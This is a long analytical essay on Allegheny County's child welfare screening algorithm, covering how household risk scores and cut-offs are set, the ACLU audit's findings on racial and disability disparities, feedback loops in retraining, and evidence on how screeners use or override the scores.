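The software scores every child in the household, including children the caller did not mention. County staff had to assess every child on a report even before the tool existed. Screeners see only the highest score, a practice that began with the tool.

The ACLU illustrates this with a hypothetical family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The five-year-old is the alleged victim. The county could show the screener all three scores, or only the five-year-old's. Under its actual rules, the 15-year-old's score labels the household "high-risk" and makes investigation the default. The screener sees the label but no scores, so nothing on the screen indicates that the concern comes from the teenager's records and that the alleged victim scored near the bottom.

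Using the highest score among a household's children is reasonable because one child in danger is enough to justify a visit, and an average would understate that child's risk if the siblings were safer. But every estimate contains some error, and the highest of several estimates is the most likely to be too high. The more children a household has, the more likely such an error is to set its score.

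Some arithmetic shows how strong the effect could be. The top three bands hold 15 percent of the children, so one child has a 15 percent chance of scoring 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, the chance that at least one of n children did so would be

1 − (1 − 0.15)ⁿ

If each child has a 15 percent chance of a high score and the scores are independent, the chance that at least one child in the household scores high is 27.8 percent for two children, 38.6 percent for three and 55.6 percent for five. But siblings share parents, an address and often a history with the agency, so their scores tend to be similar. If three siblings always had identical scores, the chance would stay at 15 percent, so the real figure for three siblings is between 15 and 38.6 percent.

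Consistent with this, the developers reported that V2's high-risk rule would cover about 24 percent of all reports, although only 15 percent of children score 18 or above. They could have avoided this inflation by ranking households by their maximum scores, so that each band held 5 percent of households. The model would have been the same, but a household score of 20 would have meant the top 5 percent of households.

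### The thresholds

The protocol then turns the household's score into a default decision. The county has changed the cut-offs several times, sometimes without changing the model.

| Period | High-risk rule: investigate by default | Low-risk rule: close by default |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 to November 2018 (V1) | Removal score of 18 or more | None |
| From November or December 2018 (V2) | Highest score of 18 or more, and a child aged 16 or under | Highest score of 10 or less, and every child at least 12 |
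| From October 2019 (still in force in April 2024) | Highest score of 18 or more, and a child under 16 | Highest score of 12 or less, and every child at least 7 |

The sources differ on some details. The V2 report sets the high-risk age limit at "16 years or younger", but the message on the screener's display read "under age 16". Rittenhouse and colleagues give the 2018 low-risk cut-off as below 11 in their main text and below 10 in an endnote. A plain-language summary of the audit by Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues combines the old low-risk score with the new age limit. The audit itself and Allegheny County DHS agree on the rules in the last row.

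The county chose V1's cut-off to catch as many children as possible who were at raised risk of fatal or near-fatal abuse. V2's low-risk rule covered only 4 percent of reports. When the county widened it in October 2019, a family with an eight-year-old and a highest score of 11 went from having no default to a default of no investigation, a change that no measure of the model's accuracy would have shown.

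The high-risk rule can also combine facts about different children. If the teenager in the ACLU's example were 17, the household would still qualify, because one child has the qualifying score and another meets the age limit.

### What the auditors examined

In July 2021, the county gave the auditors the data and documents they had requested. These included anonymous entries from 2010 to 2014, with roughly 800 variables. There were about as many entries as the developers had used for V2. The auditors also had the weights for several versions of the tool and three months of records from its live use in early 2021. They computed the scores that past families would have received, compared Black households with others, and retrained the model without certain kinds of record to see what changed. Like the county, they counted a household as Black if the records identified at least one person on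 the report as Black.

Most of their results concern V2.1, their name for the weights they understood to be in use in July 2021. The county had produced these weights by the V2 procedure and then updated them. But Rittenhouse and colleagues date V3 to July 2019, and Allegheny County DHS labels scores from that month onwards as V3. The accounts conflict over which version screeners were using in early 2021. V3 uses some different inputs, so the audit's figures may not hold for it.

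The auditors' training data also differed slightly from the developers', with a few thousand extra entries and a small number of the originals missing. Their baseline model had an AUC of 0.739, compared with the 0.760 the developers reported for V2. Because the families in the data came to the county's attention before the tool existed, the results show how the tool would have labelled them, not what screeners would have decided. The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published.

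### Probation, jail and permanent marks

In the audit data, 27 percent of Black households included someone with a juvenile probation record, compared with 9 percent of other households. Black children named as alleged victims were almost three times as likely as White ones to be on probation or to have been on it before. Probation records reflect decisions by police and courts as well as young people's conduct, so any unequal treatment by police or courts can carry over into a child welfare score.

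When the auditors removed the probation data and retrained the model, its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, or about two fewer correct rankings in every 1,000 pairs of children. Yet the share of households with a probation record that the tool would label high-risk fell by more than 10 percent.

The loss of 0.002 in AUC is small even by the standard the developers used to choose λ. They were willing to give up as much as one standard error of AUC for a simpler model, and V2's published confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.006 on the test data. Still, AUC is an average over all pairs, so a probation record might matter a lot in a few cases without changing the average much. The developers had little reason to prefer either model on accuracy as they measured it, and whether a probation record should count against a household was a policy decision.

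Some of these variables record whether a person has *ever* been in a system. A parent who spent one night in the Allegheny County Jail at 19 still has the "ever in" mark at 40, regardless of the charge or whether they were convicted, and can do nothing to clear it. Other variables account for time, such as months in jail over the past year, so the permanent mark is only part of how jail affects a score.

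An old jail booking can stay on record longer than an allegation about the care of a child, because the case system deletes child protection reports, and the model cannot use a deleted report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services explained in 2019 that the system deletes unfounded reports after one year and 120 days, and founded ones after five years and 120 days or when the child turns 23. Rittenhouse and colleagues add that a 2018 change in state law lets counties keep, in their own databases, reports that the state has erased.

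The jail mark applied to 65 percent of Black households and 40 percent of others. Retraining without any of the "ever in" variables again lowered the AUC only from 0.739 to 0.737. The more people a report names, the more likely it is that at least one of them has such a mark. Among reports naming five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others. Removing the "ever in" variables narrowed this gap from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points, so permanent marks explain only a small part of it.

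### Why public services leave more of a trail

Suppose two fathers see a therapist for depression. One has Medicaid, which pays for the sessions through a county programme, and the county keeps a record. The other uses an employer's insurance, so the county has no record of his sessions. The first father's behavioural health variable is 1 and the second's is 0, so the model treats the second as if he had never sought care.

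Such a variable can predict removal even if therapy has no connection with danger to children. People who use public services have more contact with officials, who may report what they see. They are also poorer on average, and poverty is associated with removal for the reasons discussed earlier. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) also asks whether relying on the tool would disadvantage people who had sought government help. Conversely, a family that pays privately for addiction treatment may score too low, which makes a child in danger there easier to miss.

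V2.1 used only three behavioural health variables: whether the alleged victim had any history in the county's records, whether the alleged perpetrator did, and how recently a parent had used a service. The auditors looked for children whose variables were identical except for the one about the alleged perpetrator's history, and found several matches in both the older data and the live records from 2021. The children whose alleged perpetrator had a behavioural health history scored zero to three points higher than their matches.

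Three points can raise a child's score from 15 to 18, where an investigation is the default instead of the screener's free choice. The auditors do not say how often this happened, and several matches are too few to estimate it. Removing the behavioural health data and retraining the model lowered the AUC by less than 0.01.

The county replies that using a service does not always raise a score. In V1, receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. The effect depended on who used which service, how recently, and for how long. This is a fair correction to the claim that the tool penalizes every use of public help, but the two fathers' scores can still differ because of who paid for the same care.

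### Who gets the high-risk label

Under the household rule, the tool would have labelled 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households high-risk. When the auditors looked at children individually, the two groups had similar shares of children at every score except 1 and 20. The gap widened when they combined the children's scores into one household score.

Household size does not explain the gap, because Black households had higher scores on average than other households with the same number of children. The difference at a score of 20 probably contributes, since one child with that score is enough to give the household the same score. Siblings' scores may also vary more in some families than in others, and wider variation raises the maximum even when the average stays the same. The auditors' definition of a Black household could also contribute.

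Scores from actual use show a gap in the same direction. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 47 percent of Black children and 39 percent of White children had received a score between 15 and 20 under V1 by the end of 2017. The groups may differ in danger as well as in how readily officials remove children, so neither comparison establishes that the tool treats children in equal danger unequally. The comparisons also don't show whether screeners working alone would have done better.

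The combining step also affects how accurate the tool appears. Suppose no child in the ACLU's family of three enters foster care in the next two years. A test that treats each child separately counts two correct results (the scores of 5 and 10) and one error (the 18), while a test of how the county treats the family counts one wrongly flagged household. The developers' AUC comes from testing children separately, but screeners work with household scores.

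The auditors tested six pairings of a method for combining scores with a method for counting outcomes. The tool often did best when they measured children individually, as the developers had. When they used household scores or outcomes, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false positives and wider racial differences. They also measured how well the tool ranks families across racial lines, for example whether it ranks a Black family that later had a child removed above a non-Black family that did not. On this measure, the tool performed worse for Black families in all six pairings.

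Vaithianathan and colleagues published some results for whole reports. In calculating the placement rate for reports under the high-risk protocol, they counted a flag as correct if any child on the report entered foster care. They also tested the high-risk label against hospital records. The odds of a later hospital visit for injury were 1.89 times as high for non-Black children on high-risk reports as for other non-Black children. For Black children, the figure was 1.41. The label is therefore somewhat predictive of injury in both groups, but less so for Black children. One possible explanation is that the label also covers more Black children at low risk.

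The developers included cancer as a check, since a child welfare score should not predict it. Across all children there was no clear link. But among non-Black children, the odds of cancer were 1.68 times as high for those with high-risk reports, a statistically significant difference in the developers' own test. Some of the apparent link with injury in that group may therefore come from something other than danger at home, such as how often families use the hospital or how well the records match.

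### The county's answer on access to records

The main defence of the inputs is that the tool used only records screeners could already open in the Data Warehouse. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that screeners can see all the information behind the score but may lack the time to review it or the knowledge to weigh it. Processing a typical report takes 30 to 60 minutes.

This answers the charge that the tool gave people access to private files they couldn't see before, but it is less convincing as a claim that nothing changed for families. A screener in 2015 might have missed an old jail booking, or found it and judged it irrelevant. The software counts every such booking and gives it the same weight each time. That gives families some protection from a careless or prejudiced screener, but it also means no one can read the details and set the record aside before it affects the score. The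 screener can still set it aside afterwards, but without knowing how many points it added.

On race, the county says it left the variable out because including it did not improve accuracy. It acknowledges that other inputs, such as criminal history, correlate with race. (HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race among the tool's inputs, which is a mistake.)

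Allegheny County DHS also argues that critics should compare the tool with realistic alternatives. Most states use checklists that caseworkers fill in by hand, which have to be short and often include subjective items. In a California study, 74.9 percent of the children whom a similar model placed in its highest-risk group entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of a group of the same size that a common checklist rated highest. The result favours models over checklists at predicting removal. But the California model used only child protection records, so the result does not support including data from jails or behavioural health services.

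### Disability and the federal inquiry

The behavioural health variables also raise a legal question. The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) forbids state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability, and many mental health conditions count as disabilities under it, as does recovery from addiction. Robyn Powell, a law professor interviewed for the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, argues that the ADA bars screening criteria that single out people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein replied that she knew of no child welfare risk assessment, on a computer or on paper, that ignores parents' mental health and substance use. She also called the tool "advisory only".

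Her reply shows that the practice is standard, but not whether it is lawful. A parent's untreated psychosis can clearly affect a child's safety. A variable that records any contact with publicly funded care is a harder case, because it makes little distinction between a parent who is managing a condition well and one who is not.

Several people filed civil rights complaints about the tool in the autumn of 2022, and federal civil rights lawyers began looking into it, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County child welfare algorithm faces Justice Department scrutiny* (2023). Robin Frank, a family lawyer, filed one for Andrew and Lauren Hackney and filed or helped with others for two more families. The county had taken the Hackneys' seven-month-old daughter into custody in 2021, after a hospital treated her for dehydration. Lauren has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder,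 and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke.

Frank, the family's lawyer, says a caseworker told the Hackneys that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. If so, someone outside the screening office knew the result, against the county's rules. The Hackneys' score is not public, and it is unclear whether the tool affected the decision to remove their daughter, which followed a medical emergency.

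Frank told the ABA Journal that the Justice Department opened a formal investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment. According to an Associated Press report carried by Beaver County Radio, the investigation concerned whether the county's use of the algorithm discriminates against people with disabilities or other protected groups. It was still open when the ABA Journal published its article in its December 2023–January 2024 issue. Whether it has since ended, and how, is not established. The county has kept using the tool, which is consistent with either a closed inquiry or one that never reached a decision.

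## How past scores and investigations shape later data

Allegheny County has used the tool for ten years, so many of its records date from a time when scores helped decide which families got a visit. Scores can alter later data in three ways, each creating a different feedback loop.

In the record loop, an investigation leaves records about a family, such as a parent's jail booking, that raise the family's score the next time somebody calls. In the label loop, scores influence which children enter foster care, and developers then retrain the model to predict those removals (its "labels"). In the prevention loop, a visit helps a family and prevents a removal, so a retrained model rates similar families as fairly safe.

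The record loop can begin with the first call after launch, because the model uses a family's current records even when its weights stay fixed. The label and prevention loops can begin only when developers retrain the model, so whether they occur in Allegheny depends on which years of data the developers used for training.

### Two families who behave alike

Suppose two families behave identically, but one has an old record and the other has none. The record raises the first family's score, and the county investigates that family with a probability of 0.6 in any year, compared with 0.3 for the other. Any investigation, of either family, has a 20 percent chance of adding a new record. The expected number of new records per year is then:

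Family with a record: 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

Family without a record: 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

A year of investigations produces about 120 new records among 1,000 families with an old record, and about 60 among 1,000 families without one. An analyst would conclude that an old record doubles the chance of a new one, which is true of the records even though both groups of families behave the same way.

All of those records may be accurate. If an investigator finds drugs in one home and the police book the parent, the booking is correct, but the same drugs in the other home go unrecorded because nobody visited. Correcting false entries would not close this gap, which arises even though the investigator and the police followed their instructions and the model worked as specified.

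The feedback loop can also hide danger. When the county keeps closing reports about a family, little information accumulates in its file, which tends to keep the family's score low when the next call comes in.

The growth of the gap depends on how the model uses the records. If the model considers only whether a family has any record, the gap eventually closes, because about 6 percent of families without a record get one each year and move up to the higher rate of investigation. After ten years, 46 percent of them would have one. If each further record raises the score again, the gap can keep widening. V2 used both counts and yes-or-no marks. It also counted past reports, but the score can influence only what a visit adds to the file, and the count of reports rises with every call whether or not the county investigates.

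An analyst who knew how often the county visited each family could correct the distortion by dividing each family's records by its visits. This gives 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2 for one family and 0.06 / 0.3 = 0.2 for the other, which correctly shows no difference. V2's counts and marks don't include this correction.

### Retraining on data the model has changed

Computer scientists study the label and prevention loops as "performative prediction". In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate because it expects a borrower to default, and the high rate makes default more likely.

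Standard machine learning assumes that training data come from one fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the data that result when people act on a model with weights θ. Retraining then follows this rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimizes E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Z is a case with its outcome, ℓ (the loss) measures how wrong the model is about that case, and E is the average over all cases. In words, the developers put the current model into use, collect the data that follow, find the weights that best fit those data, and repeat the process with the new weights.

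Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the rule with a biased coin, and we can adapt their example to removals by inventing some (unrealistically high) rates. Suppose that, without a model, courts remove children from 70 percent of investigated families with a record and 30 percent of those without one. Suppose also that once officials act on a model, each group's removal rate shifts by a quarter of the distance between the model's prediction and 50 percent.

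The first model learns from the old data and predicts a 70 percent removal rate for families with a record. Officials act on that prediction, which raises the actual rate to 75 percent. The second model predicts 75 percent, and the rate rises to 76.25. In later rounds the rate levels off at about 76.7 percent, where the model's prediction matches the rate it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. An auditor would find it perfectly calibrated, although almost 7 of every 77 removals happen only because officials acted on the predictions.

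If acting on a prediction instead prevents removals, the rate for families with a record falls and settles at 66 percent. The model then understates how many removals there would be without the help.

Retraining settles when each round changes the model less than the last. In this example, each change is a quarter the size of the previous one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the loss changes smoothly with the data, the loss curves strongly enough to have a single best set of weights, and a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

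A sharp cut-off can break the last condition. Suppose that 40 percent of families with a particular warning sign will have a child in foster care within two years if nobody visits soon, and 10 percent will if somebody does. The county visits every family with a predicted chance above 20 percent. The first model predicts 40 percent, so the county visits these families and placements fall to 10 percent. The retrained model predicts 10 percent, so the visits stop and placements return to 40 percent. The next model then predicts 40 percent again, and the cycle repeats. Each model fits its training data, but the county stops visiting these families whenever it uses a model trained on the results of earlier visits.

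The high-risk protocol is a less strict cut-off than this, because supervisors can override it and a small change in the weights would move only a few households across the line. V2's developers also trained only on investigated reports, so their data already reflected any benefit from a visit. A prevention loop would arise in that kind of model only if the help itself changed, for example if a new drug programme kept more children at home.

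### Why a stable model can still be a bad one

A stable model fits the data that it helps to produce, but a different model might have produced better data. In the coin example, a model that predicts 90 percent for families with a record and 10 percent for the rest has the smallest average squared error, 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Acting on its predictions raises the removal rate for families with a record to 80 percent. The prediction for them is then 10 points too high, but the average error is still lower because lopsided outcomes are easier to predict than even ones. A developer who fully understood the loop and cared only about accuracy would choose this model over the stable one, though it causes more removals among families with a record.

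In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct a case in which repeated retraining leads to the worst possible model, even when judged by the loss function used in training. With suitable numbers, each round of retraining shrinks the model's single weight by a quarter and raises the actual loss, which approaches its maximum as the weight approaches zero. The example shows that this can happen, not that it usually does. Perdomo and colleagues had earlier proved that, under fairly strong conditions, stable models (those that retraining no longer changes) are close to the best ones. Miller and colleagues reply that this guarantee is empty in many settings because "close" covers such a wide range.

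Researchers have since proposed gentler ways to retrain models. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, describes one that slows the updates to prevent large jumps and another that protects groups with few cases in the data. These methods may keep a model stable, but they still evaluate it by its prediction error. For a tool like Allegheny's, that would mean counting wrong predictions of removal, so a needless removal would add little to the error if the tool had predicted it.

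### Runaway feedback in policing

The most thorough theory of how past records shape later ones comes from policing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one police officer who covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a ball for every recorded crime, red for A and black for B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and goes to the matching neighbourhood. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn.

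The basic version rests on four assumptions:

- The officer's destination depends only on the crimes recorded so far.
- The records hold nothing about a crime except that it happened.
- The officer finds crime at its true rate in whichever neighbourhood the officer visits.
- Crimes enter the data only when the officer discovers them.

If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run mix of colours is random rather than even, with odds that depend only on the balls it started with. If a visit finds crime 10 percent of the time in A and 11 percent of the time in B, all the officer's visits go to B in the long run, whereas a split proportional to the crime rates would send about 52 percent there. The small difference compounds because a visit to B is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes another visit to B more likely.

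Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in two neighbourhoods of Oakland, California. If visits had been proportional to estimated drug use, the officer would have gone to the neighbourhood with more of it 57 percent of the time. In the simulation, the officer ended up going there every day. This happened even though they removed a random 1 percent of the balls in each round, which made old records fade.

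### How hotline reports differ

The fourth assumption fails for child welfare. A high score cannot lead to an investigation of a family that nobody has reported, and most reports come from outside the child protection office. In the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied, relatives made 17 percent of the neglect reports, schools 13 percent, police and other legal sources 12 percent, medical staff 9 percent, and therapists 8 percent. The largest category, at 22 percent, is labeled only "agency". Some reports come from the county's own child protection workers, but the paper does not give their share.

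Ensign and colleagues extended their model to include crimes that residents report, and they conclude that such reports weaken the loop without removing it. In their formula, if discovered and reported crimes have equal weight and the rates are 10 and 11 percent, B's long-run share is 53.6 percent, close to the correct 52.4. If the rates are 10 and 20 percent, B gets 73 percent instead of 67. The loop still exaggerates the difference, but without runaway feedback. However, in a more realistic simulation, PredPol, a commercial policing program, still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with a large number of reported crimes in its data.

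The formula also assumes that residents report crime at its true rate, regardless of where the police have been. Some calls to a child protection hotline may look independent but result partly from an earlier investigation. An investigation can bring a family into contact with therapists, nurses and social workers who must report what they see, and a neighbour who noticed the investigator's visit may be quicker to call. The number of such calls is unknown, and it is the most important unknown in applying the theory to Allegheny.

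Two other differences have opposite effects on the loop. The officer in the urn model can be in only one place, so every visit to B means one fewer to A. The county has limited staff but no fixed quota of investigations, so a high score for one family does not automatically mean that another family goes without a visit, which weakens the loop. The second difference strengthens it, because an officer who finds nothing adds nothing to the urn, while even an unfounded child protection report stays on file for more than a year.

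On balance, the hotline is more likely to exaggerate existing differences between families than to create a runaway feedback loop. Even a few points could change whether a household near the cut-off is classed as high-risk.

Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that does not change the model. If police go to a neighbourhood 90 percent of the time, the analyst discards 90 percent of the crimes they discover there before passing the data on. This has the same effect as dividing each family's records by its chance of a visit, which the county could estimate from its past screening decisions. But the fix leaves outside reports largely unchanged, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may stop working if those reports do not reflect the true rates.

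### What the Allegheny models learned from

Risk scores cannot have influenced the labels used to train V2. Its developers used reports made between April 2010 and July 2014, and the two-year follow-up for the last of these ended in July 2016, a month before any screener saw a score. V1's training data came from the same period. Allegheny County DHS describes it as nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014.

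V1's second target was a new hotline report, the outcome that earlier contact with officials could most easily inflate. The county dropped this target from V2 because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

The training period for V3 is not established, but its launch date limits how recent the training reports could be. If V3 went live in July 2019, as Rittenhouse and colleagues report, only reports from mid-2017 or earlier could have a full two-year outcome by then. At most about a year of its training reports would come from after the tool's original launch. For reports from late 2014 onwards, some of the removals could also have followed a later call that was scored. The ACLU audit implies that V3 arrived after July 2021. In that case, its developers could have used almost three years of reports that screeners had handled with a score in front of them.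 The county could settle the matter by publishing the dates.

Training a model on data from before the tool does not prevent the record loop. V2's weights came from such data, but the software applied them to whatever was on file on the day of the call, including anything an earlier high score had helped to put there. The weights may also fit newer records poorly. They reflect what a jail booking indicated when screeners chose every discretionary investigation themselves. The training data contained no bookings from default investigations, so the model could not have learned to discount them. Retraining on recent data could correct this, but it would also bring in removals that scores had influenced.

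The county does not let investigators see the score, so an investigator cannot seek a removal because a family scored 19. But the score can still influence removals indirectly, and so affect the labels in later data, if the investigator knows the family's history. An earlier high score may have led to a visit, and the visit to a jail booking, which may now make the investigator more inclined to seek removal.

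Whether the label loop would raise or lower scores after retraining depends partly on how the developers treat reports that nobody investigated. Suppose again that two groups are equally dangerous, that the county visits 60 percent of one and 30 percent of the other, and that 10 percent of visits to either end in removal. A developer who trains only on investigated reports finds a removal rate of 10 percent in both groups. A developer who trains on all reports and counts unvisited families as having no removal finds rates of 6 percent and 3 percent, a difference that comes only from how often the county visited each group. V2's developers used investigated reports, which avoids this mistake but leaves the problem of selective labels.

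That choice could even make the label loop correct itself. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that, after the launch, more of the highest-scoring reports led to an investigation with no foster care placement within six months. In an invented example, the county used to investigate 60 of every 100 such reports and 30 ended in removal, and it now investigates 80 and 34 end in removal. The removal rate among investigated reports has fallen from 50 to 42.5 percent, so a model retrained on them would give similar families lower predictions. Whether the actual rate fell depends on how much removals rose relative to investigations.

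The county's data can also shift for reasons other than feedback. For example, the public benefit records had changed format, and Vaithianathan and colleagues left them out of V2.

### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured a complete loop of any of the three kinds in child welfare. The nearest evidence is the 2025 study by Rittenhouse and colleagues, which covers the first half of two of them. Default investigations made a parent more likely to go to jail, and jail records feed into the model. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this to mean that investigations uncover crime in the home. That fits the example of the two families, since crime in a home that nobody visits leads to no booking. The study did not follow the families to their next score, so it is unclear how many points the extra jail records added or whether they led to another investigation. The study also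 found that children had fewer injuries, which is the first half of a prevention loop.

Other work describes the loops without measuring them. The ACLU points out that the tool influences the removals used to judge its accuracy. Saxena and Guha (2023), in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, spent two years observing a child welfare agency where caseworkers collect information about families and enter it into algorithms that inform decisions about those families. Feedback has a more direct route there than through Allegheny's automatic link to county databases.

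### A study that could measure them

The county could measure the record loop with data it already holds. Researchers would take households with a child under 16 whose highest predicted chance of removal fell just below or just above the cut-off for a score of 18. Families on either side should be nearly alike, except that those above the cut-off faced a default investigation. Researchers would then keep the model's weights fixed and compute the score each household would receive one, two and three years later.

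They would need to score every household, including those that nobody reported again, because an investigation may itself change who gets reported. They would also need the records exactly as they stood on each date. Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they calculated for past reports may reflect a little information that the county entered later.

Dividing the average rise in later scores from crossing the cut-off by the rise in the chance of an investigation would then give the effect of an investigation. If crossing the cut-off raised the chance of an investigation by 20 percentage points and later scores by half a point on average, each extra investigation would have added an average of 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 points. This calculation is valid only if crossing the cut-off changes later records only through the investigation.

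A higher score later on could also mean that the child was in more danger, so the researchers would compare hospital injuries in the two groups. If scores rose among the investigated families but injuries did not, the most likely explanation would be more contact between officials and those families. Breaking the score down by type of record would show whether jail, child protection or behavioural health data caused the rise. Finally, the researchers would check whether these families were also more likely to be investigated again when a similar call came in.

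According to interviews that Allegheny County DHS summarizes, some screeners reran the tool with slightly different data to work out how it calculates its scores. If they did this with households near the cut-off and kept the result they preferred, the families on either side would no longer be alike, which could make the comparison unreliable. An unusually large number of households on one side of the cut-off would be a warning sign.

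The label loop is harder to isolate. Researchers could compare models of the same kind fitted to reports from before and after the launch, but much else changed in those years. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania amended its child protection law to widen the definition of abuse and the list of people who must report it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses the general problem of detecting when a model has shifted its own data. Abuse reports could serve as a partial check in Allegheny, because the county investigates all of them regardless of score. A stronger test would switch off the default at random for a small share of reports near the cut-off, then train one model on those reports and another on the rest. The Colorado trial has already randomly chosen which workers saw scores, so researchers could follow its children for longer, although 4,681 children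 may be too few to study an outcome as rare as removal.

The same comparison at the low-risk cut-off would test the loop in reverse. Researchers would look for children whose later scores stayed low after the county closed a report by default, even though the number of injuries recorded by hospitals did not stay low.

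## What workers do with the score

In Allegheny County, a score alone does not trigger an investigation of a family. The county relies on screeners and supervisors to notice when the score is misleading.

Workers can notice problems with a score because they have information the model lacks. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post from a research lab at the University of Minnesota, describes a report about a couple with a one-year-old son. A relative said the house was filthy and that both parents were using cocaine and had left the boy unsupervised. Records showed past drug problems. But the person the county sent found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year, and a father who was working but said he was using drugs again. The model can use the records and a broad category for the allegation, but not the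 clean house or the father's admission.

Staff also need the authority to disagree with the score, and how much they have depends on the score itself. For most reports the score is advice, and a screener who thinks it is wrong can recommend the opposite. Under the high-risk protocol, disagreeing requires a supervisor to override the default and write down the reasons. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) report in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* that the tool's designers hoped the writing would make supervisors reflect, but staff called it tedious.

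### When the screen showed the wrong score

During the first 17 months of V1, a fault caused some database queries to return zero incorrectly. A parent with several earlier reports might be scored as having none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used the fault to test whether staff follow a wrong score, which would be unethical to test by introducing errors on purpose.

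Researchers recalculated the score each report should have received and compared it with the one shown on the screen. They excluded reports that the law required the county to investigate, reports on families already under investigation, and reports with no score, which left 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017. In most cases, the displayed score was equal to or close to the correct one.

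Staff were clearly using the tool. The county investigated about 45 percent of these reports both before and after the launch, but it chose different ones. The share that staff sent for investigation rose from 58 to 71 percent among reports whose correct score was high enough for a default investigation, and fell among reports with low and moderate scores.

Staff used more than the displayed score to decide which reports to investigate. Among reports displaying a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30 percent of the rest. Some reports should have triggered the default but displayed a score more than 12 points too low, and staff investigated these about as often as reports that displayed the right notice. Investigations also led to a case more often when the displayed score was too low. Among investigated reports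 displaying a score between 11 and 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those with understated scores, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Staff did less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated reports with overstated scores about as often as correctly scored ones. They investigated 57 percent of the reports that carried the default notice by mistake, compared with 66 percent of all reports with the notice. The share of mistaken ones they would have investigated without the notice is unknown. Staff closed the other 43 percent of the mistaken ones, but they also closed about 29 percent of the reports whose correct score called for a default investigation, so an override is only weak evidence that the score was wrong.

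The likely reason for the partial success is that the fault affected the numbers that went into the model, while the Data Warehouse still showed the family's real history. A screener who read the file and paid little attention to the score would have come close to the correct answer without suspecting a fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that many of the staff had learned the job before the tool existed, and they ask whether people hired later would do as well. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found no evidence that more experienced workers compensated better for the errors, although it did find that senior workers sent far more reports for investigation at the same score.

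The study's design has a weakness in the cases where staff did best, those with understated scores. The recalculated scores use the file as it stood later, and an investigation can itself change the file, for example by identifying a different perpetrator. Some scores may therefore look understated because the county investigated the report. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such changes affected the scores much less than the fault did. The study also uses the model's own correct score as its benchmark, so it measures how closely staff decisions matched that score and can't show whether staff found the children in most danger.

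This fault was a component failure, so any harm it caused would not count as harm from a system in which every part worked as specified. It is still the best evidence that review in Allegheny can limit the damage from one kind of error.

### The racial gap with and without workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, asked what would have happened if decisions had followed the score. They took V1's corrected scores for neglect reports from August 2016 to May 2018, applied their own rule that every report scoring 15 or more would be investigated, and compared the result with what staff actually did.

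Shortly before the original paper appeared, the county told the researchers that one of the identity numbers in their data contained errors, and it sent them a new dataset. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats every calculation with the new data.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) |
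|---|---|---|---|
| Original data: score alone | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Original data: staff with the score | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Original data: staff before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| New data: score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| New data: staff with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| New data: staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

In both datasets, the gap under staff decisions was less than half the gap under the score-only rule. Other results varied more between the datasets. The gap under staff decisions narrowed by 2.3 points after the launch in the original data, but by only 0.7 in the new data. The score alone was right more often than staff in the original data (51.0 percent of children versus 46.5), but less often in the new data (48.4 versus 50.4). Stapleton and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell from these data whether the score alone or staff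 were more accurate.

The comparison uses a score-only rule that Cheng and colleagues call hypothetical. County leaders have said that the tool never makes a decision alone, so no family has faced this rule. Cheng and colleagues studied it because critics feared that the county might one day automate screening to save money.

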